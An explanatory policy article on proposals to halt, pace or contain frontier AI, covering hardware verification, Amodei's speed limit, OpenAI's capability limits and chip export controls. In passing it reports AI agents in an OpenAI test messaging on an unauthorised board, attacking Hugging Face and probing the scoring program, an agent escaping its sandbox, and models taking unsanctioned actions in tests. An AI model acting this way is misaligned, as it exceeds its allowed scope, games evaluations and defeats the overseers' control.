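Training requires chips to exchange results, and inspectors could look for that exchange. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) lists several proposed tools, including taps on the network between chips, reports from the chips themselves and licences that chips need to run. According to the paper, however, such controls require knowing in advance which channel a cheat will use. Their designers also mostly had unauthorised people in mind, rather than a frontier model that tries to get around the controls from inside.

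Dean and Larsen (2026), who also co-wrote Plan A, have tested a simpler method against possible cheating. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they describe a log in which a company records the chip-hours, user, model and data for each job. The paper concludes that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work. Dean and Larsen think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the computing, a company with a million chips could still hide the work of 60,000. An error of that size might be tolerable in a slowdown, but it is large for a complete stop.

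Chips with fixed weights deal with this problem best, because no software can update the model built into them. They could still generate answers for a hidden cluster to train on, but all the answers would come from the old model. Chips that only restrict certain operations would need more testing, because skilled engineers might find ways around the restrictions.

None of this would stop people from getting more out of existing models with better prompts, tools or more computing time. MIRI's draft doesn't restrict prompting because prompting doesn't change a model's weights, and a large supply of inference-only chips would make heavy use cheaper. A halt to training would therefore slow the growth of AI capability but not end it immediately.

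Many of the tools also need more work. Fithian says that verification technology will take some time to become reliable, and MIRI would use human inspectors in the meantime. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview, Kokotajlo encourages engineers to build verification devices and kits that convert existing chips to inference-only use. This work would help under any of the three designs, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that countries with national AI institutes collaborate on it.

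### Who would stop a violator?

The United States and China could put heavy pressure on smaller countries, which depend on foreign chips, but global coverage would still matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China pause without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

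A violation by the United States or China would be much harder to punish. Fithian and Holliday study only a pause that both countries would want if each could verify the other's compliance. Fithian thinks supply controls could considerably slow a superpower that openly defied a pause, but that forcing it to pause would be far harder than reaching an agreement. Mint, which he co-wrote, relies on the logic of repeated games to deter cheating, but that logic is weak if a few months of secret work could produce a decisive lead.

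Critics point out that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that American protection did more than the treaty to stop others. The analogy understates how concentrated the chip supply is, and the treaty may still have kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been. But Scher and colleagues hold their own agreement to a stricter standard, under which four failures would be disastrous, because they believe that one superintelligence built outside it could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

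### Would a training ban need a surveillance state?

At the DealBook Summit in New York in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He would exempt narrow models such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and let companies keep selling access to existing models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*).

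This is an exaggeration if the limit covers only the largest training runs, because governments would mainly watch chip factories, chip sales and a limited number of very large data centres. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that they could do so with minimal impact on consumer hardware. Hardwired chips might need even less monitoring once the older chips were gone, but a government that decided which models a chip could run would have considerable power over what people could do with AI. Fithian and his co-authors acknowledge that the companies that owned the approved models might also become protected monopolies.

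Hodak's charge is stronger against the measures that would make a long pause secure. A 16-chip limit would cover university laboratories and small companies. Officials would question researchers about their work, and software would scan everyone's prompts for forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse some of these powers. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and international oversight, and note that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of some nuclear research. They also argue that the present course is worse, because a handful of people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument will persuade readers who think superintelligence is near, but the monitoring could still do harm. Safeguards that depend on independent courts would offer little protection in an authoritarian state.

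The ban on research is partly meant to avoid wider surveillance. Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers could eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Their draft would instead put thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of specialists under close observation, and it would have to begin while frontier training still needed large data centres.

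## What do AI companies mean by pacing the frontier?

Several heads of AI companies favour pacing, which means slowing development rather than stopping it. Pacing would not require a ban on research or a worldwide register of chips, as a halt would, and it would take fewer inspectors. Someone would still have to decide how much to slow development and have the power to make a company wait.

### The employees' request

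In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow the whole field. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

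They ask for nothing else. The statement does not call for a slowdown now, set a speed limit, or include a test for deciding when a slowdown has become necessary. It also doesn't commit the companies to anything, so people who disagree about what should follow could easily sign it. In the personal comments, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence writes that pacing can work only internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

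### Why Amodei called for a slowdown

On 12 September Amodei went further and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

Some outside evidence for this came in November from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

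The estimate relies on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Outsiders therefore need to see a company's internal models to judge how fast it is moving.

Amodei's other reason was the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on a cybersecurity task and meant to keep them isolated. METR investigated in August and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Amodei stresses that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the success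 of the group.

The attack did little damage, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, by his own guess, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The underlying misbehaviour is better documented than that timeline, and is not confined to OpenAI. According to Freedom Bunker, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

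Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
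3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while keeping export controls on chips and taking the problem of verification seriously.

Anthropic could take the first step alone, and Amodei committed it to doing so at once.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei followed this plan with an outline for legislation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The five principles are:

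1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models, and the government can block a release, internal use or a training run.
3. Embedded evaluators check that each company's safety practices are adequate and work as the company describes.
4. A speed limit stops a new model from helping to improve its successors for a set period.
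5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match.

These rules go well beyond the voluntary White House Accord that Anthropic signed in September. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* highlights mandatory testing and the inclusion of models that companies use only internally. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

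Parekh thinks the power to block training and the capability thresholds together come close to requiring a licence to train, which an agency could refuse even without an imminent danger. Parekh considers this the most far-reaching idea and the one that has had the least attention.

In September Amodei had also considered capping the compute that companies may use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap only slows it down. Lifland sees more promise in compute caps. He doubts that an agency could avoid contested judgements about which models are safe enough, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. A regulator can at least count chip-hours, though a company can mislabel them, as Dean and Larsen found. A cap also holds back careful and careless developers alike.

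### How the speed limit would work

The speed limit adds a wait to each cycle of recursive self-improvement. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company may still use the model for safety and security work after clearing it for internal use. Under the law Amodei proposes, the wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and hopes people will use the time to study the new model.

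People and older models carry on with the research during the wait, so the delay is usually shorter than the wait itself. Suppose, as an illustration, that the older model lets a laboratory work at twice its unaided speed and the new one at three times. In 60 days the laboratory does 120 days' worth of unaided work instead of 180. The new model later makes up the missing 60 days' worth in 20 days, so the laboratory ends up 20 days behind. In general, the delay from one wait is

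W × (1 − a/b),

where W is the length of the wait, a is the research speed with the old model and b is the speed with the new one. With the same speeds, Anthropic's 14-day wait would cost less than five days. If the new model allowed ten times the unaided speed, the 60-day wait would cost 48. The speed limit therefore has most effect when each model is much better than the last, which is also when people most need time to study it.

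The delays add up over successive models. Lifland projects that the longer wait, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, applied throughout, would postpone them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high.

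Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a more generous calculation and is still appalled. He supposes that AI will become unstoppable after six more generations of models, and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. Amodei asks for the longer wait only as a rule that applies to everyone. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do.

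The difference between 14 and 60 days matters because new models arrive often. According to The Indian Express, METR learned of three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. At that rate, a 14-day wait would end well before the next model was ready, but a wait of 60 to 90 days would often last until then, so the AI doing the research would be at least a generation old.

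A law would also need careful definitions. Amodei's longer wait applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. The exemption for safety work is another weak point. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety research and capabilities research. Some work is both, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

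### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied by January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic has delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

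Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay can cost Anthropic sales, but other research continues in the meantime, so dangerous capabilities may arrive only days later, as Lifland estimates.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The blog accepts that the schedule did slip, since a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk.

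Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors reward restraint, because funds that track an index had to buy the stock that day.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. OpenAI wants the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

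The requirement for safeguards closely resembles Amodei's fifth principle. The limit relative to people goes further, because it would apply even to a perfectly aligned AI. Altman and Brockman argue that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it.

As a yardstick they suggest perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

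perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A better model might give each correct token a probability of one in five and have a perplexity of 5.

A lower perplexity is better, and any developer can calculate it, so it is an attractive common measure. But a fair comparison requires testing every model on the same text, keeping that text out of the training data, and correcting for the different ways models divide text into tokens. Perplexity also would not reflect much of the recent progress, which has come from post-training and from giving models more time and tools. No score naturally corresponds to human intelligence, so it is hard to say how far above people a given score would be.

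OpenAI wants passing the first threshold to depend mainly on monitorability, or whether people can still follow what a model is doing. It has also published its own perplexity scores over time, which gives rivals some information they would otherwise lack. But Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They also set no date. Amodei, by contrast, wants Congress to pass a law and an agency to enforce it.

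### The record of voluntary restraint

OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in 2026.

| Period | Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Stronger controls after the Hugging Face attack |
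| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent escaped from its sandbox |
| October | OpenAI | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment |

*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports the August pause, and *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the September pause. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting on GPT-6.1 Astra.

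These cases are evidence that companies sometimes give something up for safety. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Amodei says Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos. But these are the companies' own estimates of what they gave up. In all but the last case, the company was responding to an accident or a danger it had already found in a model. OpenAI and Anthropic also each decided themselves when to resume.

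Development also continued around the pauses. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two even more powerful models on 9 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A delay at one company can't slow frontier development much if its rivals continue, which is why both Amodei and Altman want common rules.

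Anthropic's policy shows how competition can weaken a promise to pause. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Its commitment is therefore weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

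Anthropic's delay in November may have been more cautious than its revised policy required. But a rival can't plan around a policy that Anthropic can rewrite and interpret on its own. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic's research has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders like Cotra can't make the company act on that judgment.

### Who would hold the brake?

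Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, believes Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to his commercial ambitions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that each of the September proposals would benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring rivals to adopt tests it already runs. He also argues that bank supervisors have influence only because governments require them and can impose large fines, and that an evaluator who sat beside Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their pay would eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron before Enron collapsed.

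The November proposals partly answer this objection, since Amodei now wants a law to require the evaluators and says nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. He still has to explain who pays the evaluators and how they stay independent. Karpf would start with the Federal Trade Commission, which he thinks could already do more to hold companies liable for harm.

METR's November assessment is an early test of outside scrutiny, although Anthropic arranged it separately from the embedded evaluators. Two weeks before Anthropic's stock market debut, METR announced that the company was speeding up while its chief executive called for a slowdown. An auditor beholden to Anthropic would probably have been gentler. But METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the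 details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but it would not justify withholding them from a government supervisor with a duty of secrecy.

Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but doubts they are strong enough. A company could write a risk report that met the letter of the law and revealed little. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and keeps another that it takes more seriously. The major laboratories already test their models, so a legal duty to test adds little unless a bad result has consequences. He also reports that evaluators have not received the full access that companies promised, partly because companies want to protect their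 intellectual property.

Some founders have the opposite objection, that the rules would be too powerful. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker, he expects the large laboratories, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and then shut others out. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta likewise told the laboratories to police themselves without forming a cartel.

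These rules would not cover a start-up like Argil. If the speed limit applied only to models that advance the frontier, a company catching up could also start using its new models immediately while the leader waited. Testing and audits are more likely to protect incumbents, since a new frontier developer would have to pay for them before it had much revenue.

Le Pogam's worry about the regulator is harder to answer. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and a company could presumably challenge a decision in court. But judges would then have to decide whether an unreleased model was too dangerous to train further, which experts disagree about.

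## Can dangerous AI be kept in a few hands?

A company that slows down falls behind unless its rivals slow down too, and withholding a dangerous model achieves little if someone else soon publishes one like it. Supporters of containment want to prevent both outcomes. To stay ahead of a rival state, they would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines, guard model weights, and limit distillation (training one model on another's outputs). To slow the general spread of dangerous capabilities, they would restrict who can use the strongest models and which weights developers may publish.

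### How large is the lead?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one index and measures how long other models take to match the leaders. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models from all countries trailed the best models by about three months on average. The two figures come from separate calculations, so they are not directly comparable.

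China's position in AI depends partly on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow American ones closely. It calls following closely "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind another. Chinese developers can do this by distilling American models, adopting methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, training on the same specialised data at lower cost, or stealing secrets.

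These estimates mainly compare released models. American companies may have stronger ones in internal use, so their lead could be larger than the gap between releases. The follower may also have caught up in one skill, such as hacking, while still trailing on average, and someone planning a cyberattack needs only that skill.

### How controls could widen it

Chip controls make a rival wait. Suppose, as an illustration, that American developers have R times as much compute as Chinese developers who know the same methods. If new chips and better algorithms together multiply the Chinese developers' effective compute by G each year, they will need

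ln R / ln G

years to match what the Americans can train today. With a tenfold gap and ninefold growth (threefold from chips and threefold from algorithms), the wait is just over a year. Halving the Chinese developers' compute would add only about four months.

The same arithmetic means the leader loses less by slowing down. ChinaTalk argues that American laboratories could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than many people expect, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the previous one.

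Controls gain more time if they also slow the growth of the rival's chip supply. If G fell from nine to six in the example, the wait would rise to about 15 months. This is the main reason to restrict chipmaking equipment, which determines how many chips China can produce for itself. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits existing controls on chips and equipment with much of America's lead and wants allied countries to tighten theirs too. Without allied controls, Chinese chipmakers could turn to Dutch or Japanese suppliers for equipment that American companies may not sell them.

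Limits on distillation address the other part of the gap. A developer can check customers' identities, block accounts that send suspiciously many requests, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is valuable training material. But copying a narrow skill can take so few examples that the requests would look like ordinary use. Copying a broad range of skills presumably takes many more examples.

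A developer could also release its models later. In ChinaTalk's illustration, drafting, or learning from American models, is worth six months of progress to China. If American laboratories held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have only older models to learn from. The real gap between the two countries might hardly change, but customers would see a smaller gap because the best American models would be unreleased.

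### What reached China in 2026

The United States began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for China in 2022. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. From January 2026 officials considered each application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. One condition capped shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity sold for use in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

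Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. By then the Chinese government was blocking more of these chips than the US government was. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* relays Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The chips in Hong Kong would probably be enough for a frontier training run, going by Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, even though H200s are slower than the newest chips.

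Other chips arrived illegally. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. The patterns would not show whether the chips were in China or in a data centre abroad.

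Chinese companies could apparently rent chips that they couldn't buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the export rules did not clearly cover computing sold as a service, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

A new American rule, which took effect on 19 November, is meant to close this route. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to those four countries and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

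The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at half their theoretical speed, 750 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about four months. The rule therefore permits serious research but not training a frontier model. A company might rent just under the limit at each of several sites, although the rule counts data centres together if they share work. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that renting chips had been important there.

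### Do controls help China build its own chips?

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks that a ban on all chip sales to China would backfire. It would protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from competition at home, and they could use their profits to develop chips that compete with Nvidia's abroad. If Chinese developers relied on Nvidia instead, the United States would keep some influence over them. Huang accepts that national security requires some limits. He also has a commercial interest in selling to China, whose AI market he has valued at $50 billion.

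Amodei replied in January 2026 that China will build its own chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips, that this will take many years, and that selling chips gives China "a big boost during that time", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports Amodei, because it restricted imports of the chip to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Washington had approved the sales. But three years of American controls had already given China good reason to distrust foreign suppliers, so Huang may be right that the controls strengthened its resolve. Even so, lifting them now wouldn't necessarily weaken that resolve.

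The choice also depends on when AI becomes decisive. Suppose China would need ten years to match Nvidia if it could buy American chips freely, and seven if it could not. Controls would limit Chinese developers for the first seven years and leave them better supplied after that. People who expect superintelligence within five years can accept the later disadvantage, while those who expect it in 20 have more reason to side with Huang. Equipment controls reduce this conflict by making it harder for China to act on its stronger motive to make its own chips. A government could even allow sales of older chips while withholding the machines to make new ones, which is roughly what American policy allowed from January.

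### Can companies protect their weights?

A lead in chips is much less useful if a rival can copy the finished model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a single hard drive. A thief would avoid the cost of training and could remove the model's safeguards, but would still need many chips to run it on a large scale. Amodei wants developers to meet strong security standards, hire people to attack their systems, and work with the government against the most capable attackers.

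Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a company could keep out a superpower's spies. They argue that closing every route to espionage could take years of extreme effort. A company might have to move its staff to an isolated site and remove anyone who could not get a security clearance. Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies, and removing them would send much of that talent abroad.

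They would settle for security that stops well-funded terrorists and employees who want to leak a model. That means giving few people access to the weights, watching for insider threats, and vetting new staff more thoroughly.

Theft does more damage when the leading developer is moving slowly. A developer that is advancing quickly can regain much of its lead within months of a rival stealing one model. During a slowdown, the stolen model stays near the frontier for longer, and the rival can build on it at full speed. Anyone who wants American companies to pace themselves without China doing the same therefore has a strong reason to secure the companies' model weights first, as Anthropic says it is doing with its six-week delay.

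### Keeping dangerous models from the public

Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about terrorists having advanced AI than about China having it. They think the threat of retaliation can restrain a superpower but that terrorists are too unpredictable to deter, so governments must limit what terrorists can do. Their nonproliferation plan covers chips, weights and access to finished models.

Under the plan, sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that names the buyer, and buyers would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check that the chips were where the records placed them. A trusted server could also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within one millisecond shows that the chip is within about 100 km of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make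 it arrive faster than light allows. A chip that turned up in the wrong country could shut down. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such features to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not to eliminate them.

They propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists. They think releasing such a model could be far worse than a superpower stealing it, because nobody could ever withdraw it and terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to use it to make a biological weapon. Most open-weight models would remain legal.

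Companies would keep a model's dangerous skills available to people who need them. A virologist who proved their identity and purpose could get fuller access than an anonymous user, and the company could cut off anyone who abused that access. Filters would block harmful requests from everyone else. None of this works on an open-weight model, because its users can remove the safeguards.

Restricted release can therefore give defenders a head start, but it can't keep a capability scarce for long unless other developers cooperate. When Anthropic held back Mythos, owners of vulnerable software had some months to repair it before the model's general release. If an open-weight model with the same capability had appeared in the meantime, the restriction would have lost much of its value.

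The two aims of containment can conflict, because many of the developers who would have to cooperate are Chinese. The United States needs China's help to stop the publication of dangerous weights, but it imposes chip controls because it sees China itself as a danger. Hendrycks and colleagues think cooperation is still possible, because neither government wants terrorists to have such models. They point out that the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet Union collapsed. But the United States was not then asking Russia to accept a lasting disadvantage in the same technology.

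Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a broader case for containment in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. By containment he means society's ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down a technology. He argues that useful technologies nearly always become cheaper and spread, whatever their inventors want. A partial exception is nuclear weapons, which are unusually expensive and hard to build. His ten steps towards containment include safety research, audits, treaties and popular movements, as well as controls on chips, mainly to buy time. He fears that uncontrolled spread could end in catastrophe, but also that a state powerful enough to prevent it could become a dystopia, and he looks for a narrow path between the two.

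In November 2025, Suleyman, as head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", which would serve people and work within set limits. He still wants containment, but now puts more emphasis on controlling the AI itself. The project also makes Microsoft another company trying to build the technology he wants society to contain.

### What a few months can buy

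A seven-month lead lets a developer find dangerous abilities in its own model before a rival has them, and lets defenders prepare for some attacks. It also leaves time to slow down. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the lead would last 14 months. It would last longer if Chinese developers also slowed because they had fewer new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies.

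A seven-month lead is probably too short to build broad defences against engineered pandemics, and it does not amount to military dominance. Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The measured lead is about a fifth of that, and an army would need part of it to turn a new model into working weapons. His comparison could still hold for a shorter lead if recursive self-improvement made each month count for much more, but he doesn't show how soon that would happen.

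The US national project that Barnett and Scher describe would try to turn a temporary lead into lasting control. To succeed, it must outpace China, survive attempts to sabotage it, keep control of AI systems that are improving themselves, and use those systems to produce either superintelligence or a decisive weapon. As an illustration, if each of these four conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, the project would succeed about 24% of the time.

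Failure could also leave the United States worse off than if it had not tried. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a project stayed ahead and under control but never achieved superintelligence, the balance of power would barely change, yet China would treat the attempt as a serious escalation. They expect extreme escalation to be the typical result of trying, and human extinction to be the worst. They would rather the superpowers compete in making chips and drones than each try to be the only state with capable AI.

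Amodei would instead open his proposed chip-sharing coalition of democracies to any country that met its standards, including a rejection of AI-powered repression. He hopes the whole world would eventually join. This gives outsiders a better offer than permanent subordination. But the offer is attractive only while the coalition has something outsiders can't make themselves, so it also depends on the coalition keeping its lead.

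### Who watches the few?

The fewer people who control advanced AI, the more harm any of them could do by abusing it. Amodei acknowledges this and worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop the government from buying bulk personal data for surveillance. He would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

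Such a right need not defeat containment, because a company can let millions of people use a model while keeping the weights to itself. Most people already use frontier AI this way. But whoever controls the weights can withdraw access, and a government can order them to. When Anthropic cut off foreign users on the Commerce Department's orders in June 2026, those users had no copy of the model to fall back on.

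## Would states attack a rival's AI projects to stop them?

Export controls can slow a rival's AI projects but don't stop them. A state that thinks delay is not enough could try to disable those projects, or threaten to, before they give the rival a decisive advantage. A state that is behind may have more reason than the leader to take such preventive action.

### The commitment problem

A state that expects a rival to overtake it permanently may prefer a damaging war now to a hopeless one later. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a case where such desperation led to a disastrous war. He distinguishes a preventive attack, which a state makes because it would rather fight sooner than later, from a pre-emptive one, which it makes because the enemy is about to strike. Preventive war is usually illegal, though pre-emptive war may be legal.

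The rising power could try to avoid the attack by promising not to abuse its future strength, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was strong. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, and it can cause a war that both sides would have made concessions to avoid.

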